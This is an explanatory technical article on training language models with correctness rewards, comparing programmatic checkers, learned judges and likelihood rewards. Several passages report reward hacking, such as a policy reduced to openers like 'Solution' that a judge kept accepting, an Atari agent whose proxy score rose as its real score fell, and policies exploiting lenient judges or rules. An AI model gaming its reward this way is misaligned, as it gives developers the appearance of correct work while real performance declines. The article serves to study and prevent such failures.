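# Using a trained model to reward correct answers where no program can check them, and the risk of reward hacking

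## How a correctness reward trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use a form of this called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve the reasoning of large language models. The model writes out a solution to a maths problem or a piece of code, and a program checks the result to set the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in this checking, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

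For many tasks, no program can check whether a response is correct. Examples include writing a free-text diagnosis, a legal argument or a proof in ordinary prose. Developers can instead use a second trained model, the learned judge, to read each response and decide whether it is correct. The judge's verdict is the reward for the model being trained, which is known as the policy. But the judge makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts. In one run reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy ended up producing little more than openers such as "Solution", which the judge continued to accept.

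### The training loop

Each round starts with a prompt. The policy writes several responses, which differ because it samples its words at random. A checker assigns each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The update then changes the policy's weights to make the rewarded responses more probable for that prompt and the others less probable. The next round uses the updated policy.

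In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes training an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. At each step, the company sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The accuracy part of the reward depended only on the final result, so even a response of many thousands of words received a single accuracy score.

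DeepSeek-AI's update rule was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than the others sampled for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Take a group of eight responses of which the checker accepts one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted response gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65. Each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. (These figures divide by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead would give +2.47 and −0.35.)

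If the checker had accepted four of the eight responses, the advantages would have been +1 for those four and −1 for the rest. A rare success therefore changes the policy more than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this bias to dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

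The formula does not correct errors in the rewards. In the group of eight, the one accepted response gets +2.65 even if it is wrong, and each of the seven rejected responses gets −0.38 even if it is right.

Two further terms limit how far the policy moves. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio so that a large change in a single update adds little to the objective. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

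### Where the reward comes from

The strictest source of a correctness reward is a formal proof checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. The model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which software verifies every logical step. An attempt ends when Lean confirms a complete proof or time runs out, and the model loses one point per step, so shorter proofs score higher. Lean verifies the proof of the formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi note, does not establish that the statement captures the intended problem.

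Tests play a similar role for code, but they are weaker evidence of correctness because a program can pass them all and still fail on inputs they don't cover. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for rewarding formal verification instead.

An answer-matching rule needs only a known answer. DeepSeek-AI had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it and compare it with the reference answer. This check is quick and takes almost no compute, though a simple rule may reject "0.5" where the reference answer is "1/2".

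In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a learned judge to train policies on college-level exam questions from subjects that included medicine, law and economics. Each question had an answer written by an expert. The judge received the question, the expert's answer and the last line of the policy's response, and output 1 if the response was correct and 0 otherwise. In a variant, the reward was the probability the judge gave to its verdict, so an uncertain acceptance earned less than a confident one. This method depends on the expert's answer. Judging without one is harder, and Su and colleagues compare it to finding the first mistake in a response.

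Lean, test suites and matching rules are all programmatic checks, which are fixed programs that always give the same score to the same answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by program wherever possible, because a learned scorer is an approximation with errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

### Correctness, preference and the judge's errors

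A learned judge of correctness differs from an older kind of reward model, which predicts which of two responses a reader would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* used a preference model for general requests and programmatic checks for reasoning. To train its helpfulness model, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs of responses. Another model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The resulting score ranks responses, but no score marks a response as correct. A preference model can rank a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy correct one and still predict readers' preferences accurately. Accepting that wrong answer would be an error for a correctness judge, and anyone who knows the true answers can count such errors.

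Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 200 are correct, and a judge rules on all 1,000. The counts are invented for illustration.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Wrong response | 80 (false positives) | 720 (true negatives) | 800 |

Recall is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts (180 of 200, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts (80 of 800, or 10%). Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct (180 of 260, or 69%). The judge's verdict is right 90% of the time, but almost a third of the rewards go to wrong answers.

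Precision also depends on how often the policy answers correctly. If the same judge, with the same recall and false positive rate, grades harder questions on which only 20 responses in 1,000 are correct, it accepts 18 correct responses and 98 wrong ones, so fewer than one reward in six goes to a correct answer. Precision measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard ones, even when the judge is no worse at grading them.

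Programmatic checks also make errors, but often by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. A policy trained with such a checker therefore misses some rewards for correct answers but is rarely rewarded for wrong ones.

### What counts as reward hacking

When the reward rises and the work gets worse, researchers speak of reward hacking. The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It involves a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy reward, which the training uses. A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average. The proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

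proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, while true return of π > true return of π′.

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. This proxy is hackable because it ranks the worse plan higher. A proxy that rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks a plan above one the owner values more.

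Such safe cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some probability) are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. When the set of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in a corrected version of the theorem.

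For a learned judge, the proxy return is the probability that the judge accepts a response, and the true return is the probability that the response is correct. One accepted error can be enough to make the judge hackable. A policy that solves a problem half the time and otherwise writes something the judge rejects has a proxy return of 0.5. A policy that always writes the accepted error has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0. By this standard practically every judge is hackable, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the standard is too strict to be useful. The standard also does not establish whether training ever moves a policy from the first behaviour to the second.

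*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a condition under which correctness falls while the reward rises, assuming a fixed judge that never rejects a correct response. The condition is that, at some point in training, the correctness gained because the judge accepts more responses is smaller than the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted responses are wrong. For example, suppose that early in training the judge accepts 40% of responses and a tenth of these are wrong, so 36% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but half of these are wrong, so only 30% of all responses are correct. Someone watching only the reward would see it rise by half and miss the fall in correctness.

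Researchers also use the term for runs in which performance only stalls. Gupta and Joshi distinguish a "plateau," in which the true reward stops improving while the proxy climbs, from "divergence," in which the true reward declines.

### Early history of learned judges

The case for training a judge rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and illustrate it with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer is no easier than giving it unless the answer comes with an explanation.

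The same paper reproduced an early case of reward hacking against a learned reward model. Researchers had trained a reward model on an Atari game, frozen it, and used it to train a new player from scratch. The player's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues thought this problem was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. They sampled 100 solutions to each of their grade-school arithmetic training problems, labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved results about as much as using a model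 30 times larger. The verifier only selected answers and supplied no reward, but a problem like reward hacking still appeared. Results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then got worse, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the search finding solutions that fooled the verifier.

By 2024, *DeepSeekMath* was using a trained reward model in the training loop to score 64 responses to each question. A year later, DeepSeek-AI chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. That same year, work such as that of Su and colleagues brought back learned judges for subjects where a matching rule often could not tell whether an answer was correct.

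The assumption from 2018 has held up only in part. On hard, open-ended mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models were right more often when checking the steps of their own solutions than when writing them. On factual questions, this advantage can disappear. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one test that found no advantage and other work in which models were better at generating than at verifying. The most relevant finding for training is in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models judged one another's answers without reference answers. The stronger the model that wrote a wrong answer, the less often the judges caught it. The study used fixed sets of answers and trained no policy, but as a policy improved during training, its wrong answers would likewise become harder for its judge to catch.

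## Deciding whether a learned judge is needed

A matching rule takes little compute and rarely rewards a wrong answer, so the case for replacing it with a learned judge depends on how many correct answers the rule rejects and how much those rejections hinder training. Both vary widely with the kind of answer a task requires.

### What matching rules miss

Some reference answers are too long or loosely written for a rule to match. Among the exam questions that Su and colleagues collected, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. The reference answers in their mathematics test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, because many contained part of the working or answered several sub-questions. In GSM8K and MATH, two standard mathematics datasets, the average is about one word.

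Rules also reject some short correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether models' answers matched the references. Its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample. The table gives the recall of three widely used open-source rules on answers from a strong reasoning model. The researchers separately tested the WebInstruct-Verified dataset, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

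| Rule | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly compares strings) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math (interprets formulas) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (interprets formulas) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 throughout, but on WebInstruct-Verified two of the three rules rejected more than half of the correct answers.

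The rejected answers included "45°" where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n. Huang and colleagues also cite 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". A rule could convert the units, but it would have to use the question to determine that 0.5π is an angle. *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language in the response or the reference answer as the main cause of wrong rejections in mathematics.

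Some of these errors are easy to fix without a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle.

Recall also falls as the policy improves. The Hugging Face rule had an average recall of 0.92 on answers from two strong reasoning models, well below its recall on weaker models' answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. Recall measured on the starting model is therefore likely to be too high for the trained model.

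### What a missed answer costs

Suppose a geometry question has the reference answer 90° and the policy writes eight responses. Three are correct, but one gives the answer as 90° and the other two as 0.5π. The rule accepts only 90°, so under GRPO the two rejected correct responses get the same advantage as the five wrong ones, −0.38. With accurate rewards, those two would have received +1.29. If all three correct responses had given 0.5π, every reward would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

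Losing a whole group in this way is a realistic risk, because checker failures on responses to the same question tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight responses, where 0 would mean independent failures. They caution that the shared difficulty of a question may explain part of the correlation.

If a checker's errors were random, the learning signal would shrink by a factor of

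1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

A rule with a recall of 0.47 and almost no false positives would keep about 47% of the signal, so the policy would learn more slowly but in the right direction. But matching errors depend on how the policy writes its answer rather than occurring at random, so the policy can learn to avoid some of them by using the form the rule accepts. A prompt that asks for the angle in degrees would help.

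Huang and colleagues used full training runs to measure how much a learned judge adds to a rule. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a dataset of competition mathematics. With the Hugging Face rule alone, the model's average over six benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0%. When a small judge re-examined the answers that the rule rejected, the average reached 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. The rule alone thus produced 14.0 of the 16.3 points gained. Its share was smaller on WebInstruct-Verified, where it missed over half of the correct answers. Training there with the rule alone raised accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 36.4% to 41.4%, and adding a judge gave 45.0%, so the rule produced 5.0 of the 8.6 points gained.

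### When the choice of checker matters

A Meta study, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), compared rules and judges on answers that are much harder to match. It introduced the Principia Collection, a set of about 249,000 graduate-level problems. Each answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function, which can be written in many equivalent forms. The rule tested, math-verify (the Hugging Face rule from the table above), treated −4ni and −4in as different and rejected a correct formula because its index was called m instead of n, as in the reference.

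They then trained the same 4B model six times, once for each combination of two datasets and three checkers. Each checker set the reward by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. The scores are averages over benchmarks whose answers are mathematical objects, multiple-choice options or numbers. Before this training, the model scored 13.31.

| Source of reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
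|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (1.5B judge) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large judge) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

On DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or short expressions, the choice of checker changed scores by less than two points, but on the Principia Collection, whether training worked depended on the checker. With the rule, the model improved by only three points overall, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 5.5%. With the small judge, the model ended up worse than it started.

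The small judge, general-verifier, failed even though it recognised correct answers about as well as the large judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On 168 difficult comparisons that people had labelled, their recall was 93% and 92% respectively. But 17% of the answers that general-verifier accepted were wrong, against 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. This suggests that wrong acceptances caused the failure, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. GPT-OSS-120B also had the advantage of comparing the policy's answers with its own, because it had supplied the collection's reference answers by majority vote over eight attempts.

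In the same 168 comparisons, math-verify agreed with the human labels only 5.95% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues had included only cases on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, so one of the two had to be wrong every time. The figure shows that o3 was usually right when the two disagreed, but it doesn't measure math-verify's accuracy in ordinary use.

A second experiment in the study supports the same conclusion. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7B model on 3,000 problems whose answers the rule-based checker math-verify could check, and separately on 3,000 whose answers it could not. Training on the checkable problems gave an average score of 39.63% on five mathematics competitions when math-verify supplied the reward, and 40.87% when a 32B judge did. Training on the other problems gave 35.67% with math-verify, barely above the 35.20% before training, and 43.24% with the judge.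 Math-verify was bound to do badly on problems selected because it could not check them, so the more useful finding is that the judge added only 1.24 points on the checkable ones.

Developers can sometimes avoid needing a learned judge by rewriting the questions. Aggarwal and colleagues generated new questions on the same topics with different answer formats. Training on questions with numerical answers, which rules check best, gave an overall average of 31.19, almost as good as the 31.80 from questions whose answers were mathematical objects. Multiple-choice questions gave only 25.15. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the options let the model work backwards to an answer, and that training rewarded this shortcut.

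### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

There is also a way to use a reference answer without any checker. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their method VeriFree. The policy reads a question x and writes out its reasoning z. The training program then discards whatever final answer the policy would have given, puts the reference answer y* in its place, and calculates the probability that the policy would have written y* at that point. That probability is the reward for the reasoning. Training maximises its average over the reasoning that the policy samples:

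J(θ) = E over z ~ π_θ(· | x) of [ π_θ(y* | x, z) ]

Here π_θ is the policy with weights θ.

Suppose that after some reasoning, the policy has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer. A rule that accepts only that exact text would give a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Both rewards average 0.3, but VeriFree's doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to sample. Zhou and colleagues proved that when only one text counts as correct, VeriFree's update has the same expected value as the update from an exact-match reward, and its variance is never higher.

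The update has two parts. The first makes reasoning more likely if it led to a high probability for the reference answer. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, weighted by the same probability. If the policy reasons its way to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the probability of 6 is low, so the update has little effect. An earlier method, JEPO, gives the second part full weight, which trains the policy to write 6 after an argument for 7.

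VeriFree needs no second model in memory and has no judge for the policy to exploit. Its results were close to those of training with a judge, and sometimes better. With an 8B policy, it scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, against 65.9% for the judge-trained policy. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, it scored 38.0% against 37.1%. With a 1.7B policy, the two methods were nearly equal on MMLU-Pro, at 46.9% and 47.0%. In mathematics, the 8B VeriFree policy did better on the 2024 AIME (25.2% against 17.8%) but worse on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems (30.5% against 39.0%).

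The judge in this comparison was general-verifier, the same 1.5B model that did so badly on the Principia Collection. VeriFree has therefore matched a small judge on short answers, but this comparison doesn't show how it would perform against a large one.

The main weakness of this reward is that it counts only one way of writing the answer as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the policy, after reasoning correctly, has a 40% chance of writing 8/5 and a 60% chance of writing 1.6, the reward is 0.4. An accurate judge would give 1 for either answer. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect by adding equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset and found only a slight improvement. But mathematical answers have fewer equivalent forms than a free-text diagnosis, which a doctor could word in dozens of ways.

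Answer length is a harder limit, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53 and a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. VeriFree still did slightly better than a model trained with a judge on a dataset that included longer answers, but these were not essays or proofs.

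*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) independently tested several rewards of this kind on two 3B models, and included proofs. On short mathematical answers, VeriFree's reward did as well as an ordinary correct-or-incorrect reward, or slightly better, when the model always chose its most likely next token. The models learned essentially nothing from it on proofs, because the probability of reproducing the whole reference text was close to zero.

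The usual remedy is to reward the logarithm of the probability, which still distinguishes between very small values. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes this as generally more practical for long references, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses such a reward. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests, the log-probability reward improved the models' predictions of long reference answers, but only to the level of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the reference. The models also stopped reasoning. On proofs, one model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO's developers eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after training for about ten times as long. For now, though, likelihood rewards can replace a judge mainly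 where answers are short.

### A decision procedure

These results suggest four questions to ask in order before building a judge.

1. Is there a program that can check the answer? If a proof checker, a good test suite or a matching rule covers the task, use it. For a matching rule, first measure recall on the policy's own responses by having people or a stronger model look through a sample of the rejected ones. Correct the formatting errors, ask for a fixed answer format in the prompt, and see whether the questions could have numerical answers instead. Repeat the measurement during training, since recall tends to fall as the policy improves.

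2. Is there a reference answer? Without one, matching rules and VeriFree are both ruled out. What remains is a judge that works from a rubric (a list of marking criteria) or grades the argument itself, as a proof grader does.

3. How many forms can a right answer take? If there is one short form, a rule is enough. If the answer is a few words long and has one usual wording, VeriFree is worth trying before a judge. If it is long, or has many equivalent forms, the task needs a judge that compares the response with the reference. Where a rule still catches some of the correct answers, a hybrid verifier can keep it as the first step.

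4. What does a wrong acceptance cost? Even when errors are random, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code in which a policy scored 20.8 with accurate rewards, 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, with the formula above giving the same remaining signal in both noisy runs. The cost is higher still if the policy learns to produce the errors. When Huang and colleagues trained on WebInstruct-Verified with a judge that the policy learned to exploit, the science score ended at 35.9%, below both the starting model's 36.4% and the 41.4% from a rule that missed over half of the correct answers. If the only available judge often accepts wrong answers, the rule is the better choice, even though the policy will learn more slowly.

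## Building a judge that compares responses with a reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer only has to decide whether the response gives the same answer, perhaps in other words, without solving the question itself. Su and colleagues built such a judge for exam questions in dozens of subjects. Other designs differ from theirs mainly in what the judge reads and whether it reasons before giving a verdict.

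### What the judge reads

One of the psychology questions is how to classify an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments. The reference answer is "self-awareness guidance". A judge given this answer only has to recognise that "guidance in knowing oneself", for example, means the same thing, whereas it would otherwise need to have learned how the textbook classifies such activities.

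The judge receives the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response. Its prompt requires a YES or NO with no explanation, and a NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

The judge never reads the policy's reasoning, so a right answer that follows from a wrong argument earns the full reward. A response that gives the right answer but ends with an unrelated remark would probably earn nothing. Su and colleagues did not require a particular answer format, so they did not have to standardise the references or write extraction rules.

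Other developers give the judge less text or more. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first extracts a short final answer, for instance from a box or after a phrase such as "the solution is:", and the judge reads only that answer with the question and the reference. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge the whole response. It is designed for scoring models on benchmarks, where long responses often contain intermediate results and corrections that cause extraction rules to fail. If a response gives several answers, the prompt tells the judge to check whether later ones correct earlier ones and to compare the final one with the reference. Reading the whole response avoids extraction errors, but the judge has to process far more text.

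### From verdict to reward

The binary reward r is 1 if the judge's verdict c is 1 (correct), and 0 otherwise.

The soft reward uses P(1) and P(0), the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two verdicts:

- r = P(1) if c = 1
- r = 1 − P(0) if c = 0
- r = 0 if the judge outputs anything else.

If the judge puts all its probability on the two verdicts, 1 − P(0) equals P(1), so the soft reward is the same whichever verdict the judge outputs. A response to which the judge assigns a 60% probability of being correct gets a reward of 0.6.

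Su and colleagues then normalize the rewards with GRPO's formula, but they compute the mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch instead of over the responses to one question.

Take a batch of four responses. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Response | Soft reward | Normalized soft reward | Binary reward | Normalized binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +1.39 | 1 | +1.00 |
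| B | 0.60 | +0.39 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.47 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.30 | 0 | −1.00 |

The binary reward gives A and B the same reward, although the judge's confidence was close to 100% for A and much lower for B. The soft reward reinforces B less than a third as strongly as A.

The last step subtracts a KL penalty from the normalized reward, r̃:

r̃ − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

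The fraction is the probability of response y to question x under the current policy, π_θ, divided by its probability under the starting model, π_ref. Su and colleagues set β to 0.01. If response A has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.01 × log 20 = 0.03, and A's reward drops from 1.39 to 1.36. The penalty becomes substantial only after a large drift. For example, it is 0.5 for a 1,000-token response if the log probability of each token has risen by 0.05 on average.

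Ma and colleagues use a different reward. A response from which the program cannot extract an answer gets −0.5. An accepted answer gets 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference between its length and the reference's, up to a maximum deduction of 0.5. An accepted answer four units longer than the reference therefore gets 0.8. They added the deduction to discourage very long outputs.

### Training a small judge on a large judge's verdicts

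Su and colleagues first tried existing models as judges. The policy reached 62.7% on their mathematics test when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the rewards, but only 58.8% when a 7B model did. Running a 72B model on every response takes a lot of compute, so they trained a 7B model to reproduce the 72B model's verdicts, a technique called distillation.

They took 20,000 questions from the mathematics dataset and 20,000 from the multi-subject one. They trained a 7B policy on these questions by reinforcement learning, with the 72B model as the judge, and sampled four responses to each question. Each response was saved with its question, reference answer and verdict, for a total of 160,000 examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples to predict the verdicts. The 40,000 questions were left out of all later training.

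Humans contributed the reference answers, which experts had already written for the exams, but nobody labelled responses by hand. Su and colleagues contrast this with an earlier judge that covered only mathematics and needed about 800,000 training examples.

Su and colleagues collected the verdicts while the policy was still learning, so the examples include responses of varying quality, some of them badly formatted. They expected this variety to make the judge more robust, but they did not compare it with a judge trained on responses from a fixed policy. The policy they used was rewarded by the 72B model, so the examples do not include whatever a policy might write after learning to exploit the 7B judge.

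The small judge can only be as reliable as the verdicts it learned from. To check those, Su and colleagues compared the 72B model with GPT-4o, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each accept 30% of responses at random, they agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). If they instead agree on 94% of responses, kappa is (0.94 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.86. Su and colleagues measured 0.864 in mathematics and 0.881 on the multi-subject questions, and describe values above 0.81 as almost perfect agreement. A majority vote over ten verdicts from the 72B model made almost no difference (0.861 and 0.883), so they used single verdicts from then on.

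However, two models can agree on a wrong verdict, and no person checked the verdicts in this comparison. The figures are also for the 72B model, not the 7B judge trained to imitate it.

### Results by type of reward

Su and colleagues trained a 7B policy on 30,000 questions from each dataset, using the reinforcement learning algorithms REINFORCE, REINFORCE++ and RLOO. The binary rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. The soft rule scored the word overlap between the response and the reference answer. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Before training, the policy scored 43.4% on the mathematics questions and 15.0% on the multi-subject questions.

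| Source of reward | Maths: REINFORCE | Maths: REINFORCE++ | Maths: RLOO | Multi-subject: REINFORCE | Multi-subject: REINFORCE++ | Multi-subject: RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, binary | 57.2 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Rule, soft | 41.7 | 46.2 | 44.6 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
| 72B judge, binary | 62.7 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B judge, soft | 62.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
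| 7B judge, binary | 62.5 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| 7B judge, soft | 62.2 | 61.3 | 62.9 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

Both judges beat the rules in every column, and the 7B judge did about as well as its 72B teacher model. The soft rule did badly everywhere and in one mathematics run left the policy worse than before training. Su and colleagues suspect that extra words in a correct response lowered its overlap with the reference and therefore its reward.

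With a learned judge, soft rewards helped only in some cases. In mathematics they did slightly worse than binary rewards in five of the six comparisons, by at most 0.7 points. Su and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers are easy enough to match that the judge is usually nearly certain, in which case the two rewards are almost equal. On the multi-subject questions, soft rewards raised scores by 3.7 to 3.9 points with REINFORCE and by about 2 points with RLOO. With REINFORCE++ they made no real difference for the 7B judge and lowered scores by 1.5 points for the 72B judge.

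Su and colleagues attribute the gains to more cautious scoring of ambiguous answers. Lower noise could also explain them, since the soft reward, like VeriFree's, does not depend on which outcome is sampled. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The reversal with REINFORCE++ suggests that the choice of algorithm matters as much as the type of reward.

The judge's advantage over the rule grew with more training data. Su and colleagues used RLOO and binary rewards, and increased the training set from 20,000 questions to 100,000. With the 7B judge, the multi-subject score rose from 30.8% to 35.0% and the mathematics score from 63.4% to 65.0%. With the rule, the multi-subject score fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the mathematics score rose to 63.1% at 60,000 questions and then dropped to 51.7%. Su and colleagues do not explain these declines, but the policy may have learned to exploit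 the rule, since a response could satisfy it by mentioning the reference answer anywhere. The matching rules in the study by Huang and colleagues are stricter, so this result is weak evidence about them.

The judge also worked on questions from sources it had not been trained on. Policies trained with it scored 39.8% on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% on WebInstruct, two general reasoning datasets, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with the rule.

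All these scores share a weakness because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the tests and had also either supplied the rewards or taught the judge that did. If a policy had learned to exploit one of Qwen's errors, the exploit would also have raised its test score.

### Whether the judge should reason first

Su and colleagues left open whether a judge needs to reason to compare two answers. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already tested judges with and without reasoning, though none had reference answers. One version answered "Is the answer correct?" directly, and its score was the probability of "Yes". The other wrote out its reasoning first. A 9B model of the reasoning version used a majority vote over several verdicts to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, which raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than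 checking a solution, so reasoning might help less when the judge has a reference.

The names for these designs overlap. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, with or without reasoning first, while a discriminative judge is trained to output a correct-or-incorrect decision without reasoning first. Su and colleagues call their one-word judge generative, but Huang and colleagues call xVerify discriminative because it also gives its decision directly. The practical difference is whether the judge writes anything before its verdict.

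#### Direct verdicts: xVerify

Chen and colleagues trained 14 versions of xVerify, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They collected responses from 19 language models on 24 datasets, including multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using a different prompt each time. People then checked everything in the test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics problems and any response on which the two labels disagreed.

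They also added variations so that the judge would learn to ignore the form of an answer. They rewrote mathematical answers in three to five equivalent ways, renumbered multiple-choice options and used over 1,000 patterns to reword the sentences that state the final answer. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples.

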